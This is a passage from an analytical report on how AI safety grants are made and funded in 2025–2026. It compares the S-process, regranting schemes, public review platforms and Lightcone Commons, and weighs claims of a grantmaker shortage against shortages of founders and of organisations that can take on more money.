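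Evaluators can recommend applications from any track, so the track label is a better guide to which evaluators the funders followed than to what the projects were about. In 2025, evaluators in the Freedom track recommended $13.99 million, about half the money, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the round, admitted in September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company refused to process some recommended applications, so an evaluator could judge a project worth funding and the company could still stop the grant for reasons not reflected in the curves.

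In response, the company invited nine outside organisations onto an advisory panel and asked for their views on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms people disputed. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company says the panel has no decision-making power, and that its own earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

The fund names four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI are on the fund's 2025 list of recommended grants, which total almost $2 million for the three. They know the field well, but they may compete for money with the groups they were reviewing. The fund could ease this worry by naming all nine and publishing which grants each abstained on.

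A more basic problem was that the evaluators had too little time. They had over 200 applications, even after an earlier stage removed those without an initial endorsement. Mowshowitz says each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application for someone who reads them all. Evaluators may skim most applications, and Mowshowitz has often spent far more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many. Twelve people working 30 hours each would have only about three hours for every grant they recommended, compared with an old guess of 13 to 75 hours at Open Philanthropy.

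Time had been short before. Mowshowitz (2025) warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that even after working far more than the required hours, he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. He remains positive about the process overall. He evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that pays its evaluators and competes for some of the same donors, so he has a small interest in pointing out the fund's faults.

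### Regranting and fast grants

Five months is too long to wait for a funding decision when a researcher's salary is about to run out. Regranting avoids this delay by giving one trusted person a budget and letting them choose which projects to fund without anyone else's approval.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants scheme lets around 40 people each direct roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses each person. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Most organisations get their money within a month of approval.

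A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, and evaluators rarely add an application that hasn't. The fund subtracts the early money from whatever its evaluators later recommend, so a group that gets $50,000 early and a recommendation of $200,000 receives another $150,000.

This arrangement allows a rough comparison of quick decisions with slower ones. In 2025, groups that won a recommendation had already received $6.74 million in Speculation Grants, of which $590,000, about 9%, was more than the evaluators thought they should get. That is a good result for decisions made by one person. But the whole $590,000 went to seven listed organisations, so the figure excludes any group that received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation, and the true rate of disagreement could be much higher.

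Giving many people the power to act alone also makes it more likely that somebody funds a bad idea. If 40 grantmakers each consider a harmful project and each has an independent 2% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

A good project that only 2% of grantmakers would appreciate has the same 55% chance of being funded. Both figures are probably too high, because real grantmakers don't all see every proposal and they talk to one another. Regranting still makes sense when a failed project would only waste money, but it is poorly suited to projects such as research that could help somebody build a dangerous pathogen, where one mistaken approval could do lasting harm.

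Manifund offers a more public version of regranting. Applicants post proposals that anybody can read, and its regrantors can approve money within days. From January through October 2026, it moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of around $42,000. Some of this came from funders who use Manifund mainly to make payments, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which sent 28 grants worth $2.77 million through it. Manifund also runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund, in which the trader Marcus Abramovitch makes grants, mostly of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide within about a week.

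BlueDot makes much smaller grants. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, with an application that takes about 15 minutes and an average wait of five days. People moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time can apply for up to $200,000, with a 45-minute application and an average wait of 12 days. Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects take about four weeks.

BlueDot made nearly six grants every working day in the first ten months of 2026. It can't check each one closely at that speed, but a typical mistake costs only a few thousand dollars. The larger danger is that nobody learns which grants worked. BlueDot could find out by following up on a random sample of 100 grants a year, which would cost far less than investigating every grant in advance.

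### Open public review at grantmaking.ai

In summer 2026 a new platform called grantmaking.ai tried to make the whole review public. Anton Makiievskyi, who started the project, provided $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* invited anyone to comment on applications, most of which were public. The reviewers were Abramovitch, the researcher Gavin Leech, and Ryan Kidd, who runs a training programme for AI safety researchers. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to award to projects.

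The platform promised a priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July and aimed to finish all decisions by 28 July. It received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143.

At least 58 endorsed applications therefore got nothing from the round. Before the round ended, one of the organisers wrote that there seemed to be plenty of money and too few great applicants. Perhaps the unfunded applications were good but not great, or found money elsewhere. Even so, funders with a larger budget would probably have found more projects that the reviewers thought worth backing.

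Fewer than 6% of applications succeeded, so much of the burden fell on applicants. If each application took three hours and an hour was worth $50, applicants spent time worth about $87,000 competing for $1 million. The platform reduces this waste by passing applications on. Lightcone Commons, for example, imported them for its own first round.

Public comments can add knowledge that three reviewers lack, but early comments can also sway everyone who reads them. When a reader raised this worry, the organisers replied that they had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. It would be easy to have reviewers submit private scores first and revise them after reading the comments. The organisers would then learn whether discussion improved decisions or just made people agree.

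The platform published a retrospective in August. The team had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle its plans, and by November it hadn't announced a second round.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opens the S-process to any suitable funder. Oliver Habryka, whose team helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, designed the new platform to take less of everyone's time. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, an application has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. Evaluators can focus on subjects they know, and they can also recommend projects that never applied.

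Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, and both want a project to have $150,000, the first pays $100,000 and the second $50,000. Lightcone Commons argues that without such a rule, donors would rather let others pay first and save their own money for their favourite projects.

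Habryka estimates that funders could decide in two or three hours if they bring their own evaluator, but should allow about ten if they have to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they choose projects directly. Ten hours is a reasonable amount of time for a busy new donor to spend directing $1 million.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators. On the $45 million expected in the first round, the full fee would be $2.25 million, including $900,000 for evaluators, or an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen confirmed so far. Actual fees will be somewhat lower because the platform charges large funders less and waived its fee for the Long-Term Future Fund.

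Paying evaluators should help give them the time that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators lack. But their pay depends on how much of the funders' money they attract rather than on how accurate they are. A persuasive writer can therefore earn more than an evaluator with good judgement who writes dull notes, at least until funders can review several years of results. The platform could improve this incentive by holding back part of each fee and paying it later, according to how the grants turned out.

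Applications for the first round closed on 23 August. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided and issued a report on the round. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had already said that the funders would give it $275,000. Selected people can make grants to urgent projects immediately, without waiting for a round. If the next round funds the same project, the platform uses the first of that money to repay their budgets.

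### Speed, cost, independence and unusual projects

The table below estimates costs from Manifund's staff counts and giving forecasts for 2026, assuming each full-time employee costs $250,000 a year. For Lightcone Commons, it uses the fee instead. It leaves out the time spent by applicants and by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators.

| Method | Time to a decision | Cost per dollar granted | Who judges | Chances of an unusual project |
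| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Up to 3 months for open calls | About 2¢ | Staff, then the donor | Limited by what donors will defend |
| Longview | No standard time | About 2¢ | Staff, then the donor | Depend on the donor |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 5 months after the deadline | About 4¢ | Twelve evaluators, then the funders | Good if one evaluator is keen |
| Lightcone Commons | About 2 months after the deadline | Up to 5¢ | Evaluators chosen by each funder | Good if one evaluator is keen |
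| Manifund | Days | About 6¢ | One regrantor or donor | Good |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 days | Unclear | Staff | Good for small sums |
| grantmaking.ai | About 2 weeks after the priority deadline | Unclear | Three reviewers, with public comments | Mixed |

The differences in cost mostly reflect how much money each funder moves. If Coefficient Giving granted $409 million, Manifund's count for 2025, with the same staff, its cost would rise from about 2¢ to almost 5¢ per dollar granted. Cost shouldn't decide which method a donor uses, because the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive is about $40,000 on a $1 million grant, while choosing a project that is half as good loses $500,000 of value.

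Speed is a better reason to choose one method over another, and funders can get it by combining methods. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's scheme, for example, supports a project with a small early grant while evaluators take longer to decide whether it deserves more. This works well when the project can start small, but not when it needs a laboratory or ten employees from the first day.

The judges are also less independent than the number of methods suggests. Mowshowitz and the writer Scott Alexander both evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and for Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both. Abramovitch reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai and runs the Falcon Fund. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. A researcher who applies to four funders may therefore be assessed by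 some of the same people more than once, and a single sceptic can hurt several applications. Funders who want more independent judgement will have to look outside this circle, even if new evaluators take longer to learn the field.

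## The shortage of people who can vet projects

Several funders say that donors' money for AI safety is going unspent because too few people can investigate grants. In their view, good projects exist, or could exist, but too few people have time to check proposals or find people to start new projects.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest claim of a shortage in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He estimated in May that a new grantmaker on the organisation's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In September, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

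Both statements come from an employer that was recruiting, and Muehlhauser's post was a job advert. The other evidence is not fully independent either. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that several funders worry about finding enough staff. But Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author.

The best evidence comes from Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), written just after he left Coefficient Giving. He regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to examine them properly. He had a stake in the issue because he was about to join another funder, Astralis, but he was describing what he had seen at work. He doesn't say how many proposals this affected or how much money they needed.

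Delay can kill a project. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI lab and founded a new organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other job offers, and she thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

### Giving per staff member

The table divides the amount Manifund expects each funder to give in 2026 by the number of that funder's staff Manifund counts as working on AI safety.

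| Funder | Giving per staff member | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $83M | Estimated giving, and only three publicly named staff |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | One person, and a total from private messages |
| Lightcone Commons | $23M | Leaves out fifteen part-time evaluators |
| Coefficient Giving | $13M | Includes a share of support staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $11M | Based on a target it has since removed |
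| Macroscopic | $9M | Upper limit for giving to all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $6M | Leaves out evaluators and about 40 fast grantmakers |
| Manifund | $4M | Regrantors and donors choose most projects |

Coefficient Giving's figure rises to $23 million per person if we count only the 43 people on its AI grant teams. Hazell estimated that the whole field has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Dividing the expected $1.85 billion among them gives $31 million to $62 million each.

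These sums are large for one person to oversee, but they don't prove there is a shortage. A high figure can mean that overworked staff are missing good projects, or that a few big renewals need little checking. Two Coefficient Giving grantmakers recommended the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which is over $35 million each from a single decision. An average also doesn't show what one more person would add, because a new employee might handle $30 million of renewals that colleagues would have approved anyway.

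Staff time may still be the main constraint on Coefficient Giving's spending, but its recent growth suggests that spending can rise much faster than staff numbers. By Hazell's rough count, its programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26% to 36% a year. Its AI commitments are on course to grow by at least 185% in 2026. Unless hiring sped up enormously, each person must now be handling about twice as much money as in 2025, through larger grants and quicker decisions.

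Marcus Abramovitch, who runs the Falcon Fund, estimated in a reply to Muehlhauser that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 make grants full-time, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could do useful work if funded. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He argued that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

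### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, couldn't see how money could be going unspent when well-known groups needed it. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million: METR, Apollo Research, Palisade, the training programme MATS and the journalism funder Tarbell.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of study. Alexander argued that if this works, vetting such groups is easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. If the work is too hard for part-timers, he argued, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

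The fund's twelve evaluators distributed about $175,000 per hour of work in the 2026 main round if each spent the expected 30 hours. Coefficient Giving's 43 AI grant staff would distribute about $13,000 per hour if each worked 1,800 hours a year. Even if the fund's evaluators spent four times as long as expected, they would have distributed more than three times as much per hour as Coefficient Giving's staff.

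Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still need money:

- The group may be trying to diversify its funders, and money from other donors is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- More money might do some good, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- The group may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
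- The group may be waiting in a queue for renewal.

He added that Alexander's own information might be out of date, because a group that seems short of money may have just won a large grant that few people know about.

Of these reasons, only the rechecking and the queue result from a shortage of staff. A group that wants to diversify its funding needs other donors, and a group below the bar would stay below it however many people Coefficient Giving hired. Muehlhauser didn't estimate how much money each reason holds back, so his reply doesn't show that staff time is the main one. Another commenter suggested that he tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each of its applicants. That would take little effort and would help the fund's evaluators a great deal.

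Alexander's argument has gaps too. He claimed only that the extra money would do more good than harm, which is a much lower standard than Coefficient Giving's. He also overlooked that well-known groups may be easier to vet than unknown ones. Part-time evaluators can learn from checks full-time staff have already done, and almost all of his five examples had received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the previous year.

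Both men could be partly right. Giving each of the five groups another $10 million would cost $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI work in 2026. It could probably approve those grants with little extra work, but it would still have to find good uses for the other 95%.

Muehlhauser expected new staff on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and on creating projects. They would identify work that nobody is doing, design an organisation to do it and recruit a founder. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. A commitment of $1 billion a year is much easier to justify if the money creates new groups as well as enlarging existing ones.

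Grantmakers can add much more value by creating excellent projects than by approving good ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, who now evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, gives an example in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*. If a grantmaker creates a $1 million project ten times as good as the weakest project worth funding, moving $1 million to it from a project that just clears that bar adds $9 million of value. Correctly approving a $1 million project 1.5 times as good as the bar adds only $500,000. Creating the project is 18 times as valuable, so it is still worth doing if it takes ten times as long.

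However, this assumes that grantmakers can reliably create excellent projects. Aaron Scher, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, considered this the central question. He argued that if money is plentiful but strong applicants are rare, extra staff help only if they can find or create better projects, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence that they can. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave no success rate. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025), he had blamed the field's gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. That is compatible with a shortage of grantmakers if more staff can find more founders, but then the grantmaker shortage is partly a founder shortage.

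### Why vetting is hard

80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers have no quick way to tell whether a grant has reduced the risk, so they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. This makes staff hard to supervise. Hazell points out that a manager can check a new researcher's paper before publication, but a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's judgement of a founder.

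Some important information is also confidential. Linch Zhang, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave anonymised examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). One applicant claimed to have a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was already common there. Another had produced no results or explanation after an earlier grant. In other cases Zhang's team found credible evidence of misconduct, such as faked data or plagiarism.

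A funder that published such reasons could expose its sources, harm an applicant's reputation on weak evidence or discourage good people from applying. If it doesn't publish them, the next donor has to vet the applicant from scratch.

Bad projects can also do harm, beyond wasting money. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how common such harm is. In a reply to Zhang, someone at Manifund imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do almost nothing. Funding them all does 600 units of net good. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm.

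If a screening process stopped half of the harmful projects and half of the good ones, it would cut the expected gain in Manifund's first case from 600 to 300 and the expected loss in the second from 1,000 to 500. The reply leaned towards the optimistic case, on the grounds that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. That may be true of training courses, but it is less plausible for research that could help someone build a weapon.

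### Adverse selection

A donor who arrives late in the field also faces adverse selection, because better-informed funders have already rejected many of the projects still looking for money.

Suppose 100 projects need funding, of which 20 are good and 80 are poor. A large funder examines them all and approves 80% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones. It funds 16 good projects and 8 poor ones, leaving 4 good and 72 poor. A small donor with equally good but independent judgement then examines the rest and approves, on average, 3.2 good projects and 7.2 poor ones. Two thirds of the large funder's grants go to good projects, compared with 31% of the small donor's.

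| Projects the large funder examined | Good projects left | Poor projects left | Good share of the small donor's grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 80 | 67% |
| Half | 12 | 76 | 56% |
| All | 4 | 72 | 31% |

The middle row shows how the staff shortage affects this problem. If the large funder has time to examine only half of the projects, the small donor does almost as well as they would with first choice of everything. A real shortage of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would help a careful outside donor, because many of the unfunded projects would be ones that nobody had examined.

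The donor can also ask why a project has no money. A project that three funders investigated and rejected probably has a problem, but losing funding because Good Ventures left the subject is little evidence about a project's quality. Stein-Perlman argues that if you rate a project more highly than your peers do, it is probably less good than you think.

Some donors had made the opposite assumption. They told a colleague of Zhang's that they had funded projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would do so, only more slowly. In several cases the fund had already turned the project down, which the donors could have learned with a single email.

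Too much caution can also delay projects needlessly. Zhang once began investigating several minor warning signs in an applicant's history, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. None of Zhang's worries came true. If every funder had waited for a full investigation, the project could have lost months.

Small donors can avoid adverse selection by finding people who haven't applied anywhere. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor's account, describes three people who asked for funding only because the regrantor prompted them. No other funder had seen those requests, so none had rejected them.

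### The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund shows how a funder's grantmaking can shrink when its evaluators have other jobs. It relied mainly on part-time managers who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations. In 2022 it made about 250 grants worth about $10 million, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. For 2025, Manifund found only 20 grants from the fund, worth $1.2 million. Records for 2026 differ, but the highest figure is $1.5 million.

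The fund did run short of money in 2023. *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now* described a similar change across AI safety research, where grantmakers who had been short of projects for years became short of money within a month or two. The field's main shortage can change quickly, so any claim about it should include a date.

But when the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, more than three times what it granted in all of 2025, so a lack of money can't explain why it gave so little near the end.

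Caleb Parikh, the fund's departing lead, explained in *Closing the LTFF* that he and the other managers had work that seemed more valuable to them than making grants directly. He also said that other funders had moved into areas where the fund had once been almost alone.

Legal constraints were also a problem. Some of the grants Parikh found most exciting, to individuals, companies or work close to politics, created extra work and risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time he began to adjust which grants he would consider to suit what the host could handle. More evaluators would not have solved this, because every grant needs legal and administrative work, and a $20,000 grant can need as much as a $2 million one.

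Parikh doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more badly needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed and act on them. He also thinks full-time grantmaking leaves too little time to develop such insight, although a large volume of small grants does need dedicated staff. His account supports a narrower claim about the shortage, which is that plenty of people could read applications, but the experts whose judgement the fund valued didn't want to do it full-time.

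Donors also lost some information they relied on when the fund closed. Parikh and his colleagues didn't give its name to another fund because its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. For much the same reason, Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its evaluation of the old fund can't be used to judge the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. The new fund has a full-time head, but by November it had published none of its grants.

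### Hiring and training more grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's recruitment in 2026 shows that many people are willing to do this work. It extended its May deadline because too few people had applied, but a rejected candidate later posted an email saying that more than 1,500 had. Muehlhauser said the organisation would rather leave posts empty than hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers have little time to train and supervise new staff. Hazell agrees that experienced people who can manage others are the scarcest, and thinks Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly in the past.

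The high bar is harder to defend the more urgent the work is. Suppose a weaker candidate would spend $30 million on projects 80% as good as those a stronger one would choose. That does as much good as $24 million spent by the stronger candidate. Leaving the money for a stronger candidate to spend next year is better only if a year's delay reduces the good it does by less than 20%. Muehlhauser thinks AI is advancing so fast that delay is very harmful, which is a reason to accept slightly weaker candidates. To justify the bar, he would need to show that weaker staff fund harmful projects or take up too much of their managers' time, and he has offered little evidence of either.

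In a September post, Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively, but Manifund noted that its careers page listed no open roles by mid-October. Coefficient Giving may have filled the positions, and it still accepts expressions of interest.

Training could help, but 80,000 Hours found few formal routes into grantmaking. It mentions a programme run by the charity incubator Ambitious Impact and some placements through the Astra Fellowship. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, proposed letting more people start with very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who choose well. This is a good idea because early mistakes would lose little money, and a funder could start people with a few grants of the size BlueDot already makes. It would still take a year or more to learn who chose well, and longer for research grants.

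Coefficient Giving has also saved staff time by dropping some tasks. It handed its career grants to BlueDot in September, and it closed an open call for AI governance projects so that staff could spend more time creating organisations. But without open calls, funders may miss good projects. EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for.

### What faster decisions cost

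The quickest remedy is to spend less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Hazell thinks funders across the field now require less rigor in grant investigations than a year earlier.

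Quicker reviews lead to more mistakes, but they let each grantmaker assess more proposals. The table below illustrates this trade-off for one grantmaker who has 1,600 hours a year, when a quarter of proposals are good. A thorough review takes 40 hours and approves 90% of good proposals and 5% of poor ones. A quick review takes 10 hours and approves 80% of good proposals and 15% of poor ones. All grants are the same size, and each good one adds one unit of value.

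| | Thorough | Quick | Quick, with only 40 proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals reviewed | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Good projects funded | 9 | 32 | 8 |
| Poor projects funded | 1.5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Net value if a poor grant loses 1 unit | 7.5 | 14 | 3.5 |
| Net value if a poor grant loses 2 units | 6 | −4 | −1 |

If many proposals are waiting and poor grants do no harm beyond wasting money, quick reviews achieve almost twice as much as thorough ones, even though more than a third of the grants go to poor projects. Thorough reviews do better once the harm from an average poor grant is about 1.4 times the benefit from a good one. They also do better if there are only 40 proposals, because in this example the time saved by quick reviews has no other use. Faster reviews therefore make sense only if projects are waiting for attention, and Muehlhauser and his critics disagree about whether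 they are.

The numbers are invented, and the real error rates could be better or worse. In a September post, Coefficient Giving reported how much faster it now makes grants and how much larger they are, but not whether quick decisions turn out worse. Most of the grants are too recent to judge. Mistakes also matter more now, since it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026.

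A funder can limit the damage by starting with a small grant and investigating before giving more, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. Hazell notes that grantmakers can also make the second half of a grant depend on meeting agreed milestones. Neither precaution helps with a project that could do serious harm in its first few months.

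## The shortage of organisations and founders, and the choice between giving now and later

Better judgement by grantmakers doesn't produce new AI safety projects, because each one needs somebody to leave a job, find colleagues and start work. If every grantmaker could judge any proposal perfectly in an afternoon, they would clear the queue of applications within weeks, fund the good projects, and then run out of things to fund.

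Besides its own shortage of staff, Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *Project Tailwind*, its web page calling for founders, describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". More staff would let a funder approve grants faster, but the supply of talent would still limit how much useful work the money buys.

A rough calculation shows the size of the second problem. If 1,400 people work on AI safety, as Marcus Abramovitch estimated, the $566 million given in 2025 came to about $400,000 per person, and the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would come to $1.3 million. If each worker costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, spending the 2026 money in one year would take 3,700 people, 2,300 more than the field has. The true gap is probably smaller, because some of that money is for later years and the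 field may have more than 1,400 people.

### What an organisation must do to double

Absorptive capacity is how fast a field can turn new money into useful work. It depends mostly on how fast organisations can grow without getting worse. FAR.AI, a safety research group, is a typical case. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it won commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year. It also planned to start a governance team and a fellowship programme, and to add a third workshop each year.

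Hiring comes first, and it takes up existing staff's time. Suppose each new researcher takes 100 hours of colleagues' time to recruit and another 100 to train. Fifteen hires would then take 3,000 hours, about 11% of a 15-person group's working year. If only five senior people can judge and train researchers, each of them loses a third of the year. The group may well produce less research while growing than it did before.

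A larger group is also harder to manage. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly and previously ran the petition site Change.org, points out in *The Absorption Problem* (2026) that ten people have 45 possible pairs who might need to talk, while 100 people have 4,950. A group that grows from 15 to 30 people has twice the staff but about four times as many possible pairs, up from 105 to 435. Founders who used to settle everything in one room have to decide who can make which decisions, and some early staff will resent being left out.

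Computing and premises are easier to buy, but when to buy them depends on hiring. A group needs engineers before it can use a large computing budget well, and it needs to know roughly how many people it will have before it signs a lease.

Allardice saw GiveDirectly grow too fast during the pandemic in 2020, when it went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but many staff burned out, and he says the charity took risks he would not take again and was "simply lucky" in several places. In Uganda, it had neglected relations with the government, and the authorities shut it down when rumours spread that it was buying votes. It took two years to recover.

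An AI safety group doesn't have to supervise cash payments in rural Uganda, so it should be able to grow faster than GiveDirectly. But the field's expected giving rose by a factor of about 3.25 between 2025 and 2026, or 1.7 doublings, and FAR.AI's plan to double once in that time was already ambitious.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

A safety group also has to hire from the same pool as the companies whose products it studies. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, offers good salaries by charity standards. In 2026 it advertised senior posts at $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and generalist posts at $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the Bay Area (Kairos, 2026).

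The companies' pay advantage is mostly in shares. The Anthropic employees in its giving programme have promised an average of about $7.6 million each in stock to charity, equal to 28 years of Kairos's top salary. That counts only the stock they intend to give away. A new recruit shouldn't expect anything close to this, but the figure gives a fair idea of what someone could have given up by joining a nonprofit three or four years ago.

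In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but rules out matching the leading companies' equity. Donors could afford to close part of the pay gap, since an extra $200,000 a year for each of 50 researchers would cost $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. But no charity can offer the chance of a fortune, so charities have to rely on people who care more about the work than about getting rich.

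Anthropic's flotation could ease the shortage of founders. Many of its staff will be free to sell shares from spring 2027, and a person who already has enough money can afford to start a nonprofit on an ordinary salary. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, but nobody knows how many will leave.

### How funders try to create projects

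Project Tailwind is aimed partly at these people. Coefficient Giving is offering grants of $200,000 to more than $200 million, recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and running pitch days with partners. It doesn't promise to reply to every submission. Founders whose work is going well can ask for more money before their first grant runs out.

The effort can be worthwhile even if most early-stage grants fail. Suppose a funder gives 20 founders $500,000 each, and 17 of the projects come to nothing. If the other three grow into organisations that can each use $10 million a year well, the original $10 million has created room for $30 million a year in useful giving. The weak point is the success rate, which I made up as an illustration. Tailwind is too new to have one.

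Coefficient Giving has so far put far more into a few large grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | $160M, including $52M with conditions | Not published | Start a large alignment research organisation |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M | 2 years | Expand technical safety research |
| Epoch AI | $68M | 3 years | Roughly triple its capacity |
| Kairos | $50M | 2 years | Expand training and start new organisations |
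| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10M | Not published | Draw leading mathematicians into AI safety |

The five grants total about $358 million, slightly more than the total Coefficient Giving says it committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Coefficient Giving has also encouraged grantees to ask for more money, especially for computing and salaries.

Resolution shows how quickly this can happen. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026, and Resolution announced the grant in July. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, waited only 12 days. But quick approval doesn't make an organisation grow quickly, and the grant's terms allow for this. Resolution can count on $108 million, while the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much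 computing it needs.

The two grants also differ in where the people come from. Resolution's founding team was already working on AI safety, at the research nonprofit Timaeus and on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. If 20 such researchers move and each becomes 25% more productive, the field gains the equivalent of five researchers. A mathematician new to AI safety adds one full researcher, if the work suits them.

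Kairos tries to increase the supply of people directly. It had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant, and it hopes to have 18 by the end of the year. Applications to SPAR, its research training programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though many of the extra applications were weak. Kairos argues that the field now lacks generalists, who can run a project or an organisation, more than it lacks researchers. It will open an incubator for non-technical projects in early 2027.

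It also believes that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. If so, training can still be worthwhile even if advanced AI comes soon. However, the estimate covers only those participants and comes from the organisation that trains them.

Other incubators are much smaller. Surplus, which Manifund and its partner Mox run in San Francisco, helps founders of software start-ups with a public purpose. *Find funding fast* reports that Surplus had raised $1.5 million for its first group and interviewed 20 founders.

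### Can charities absorb the new money?

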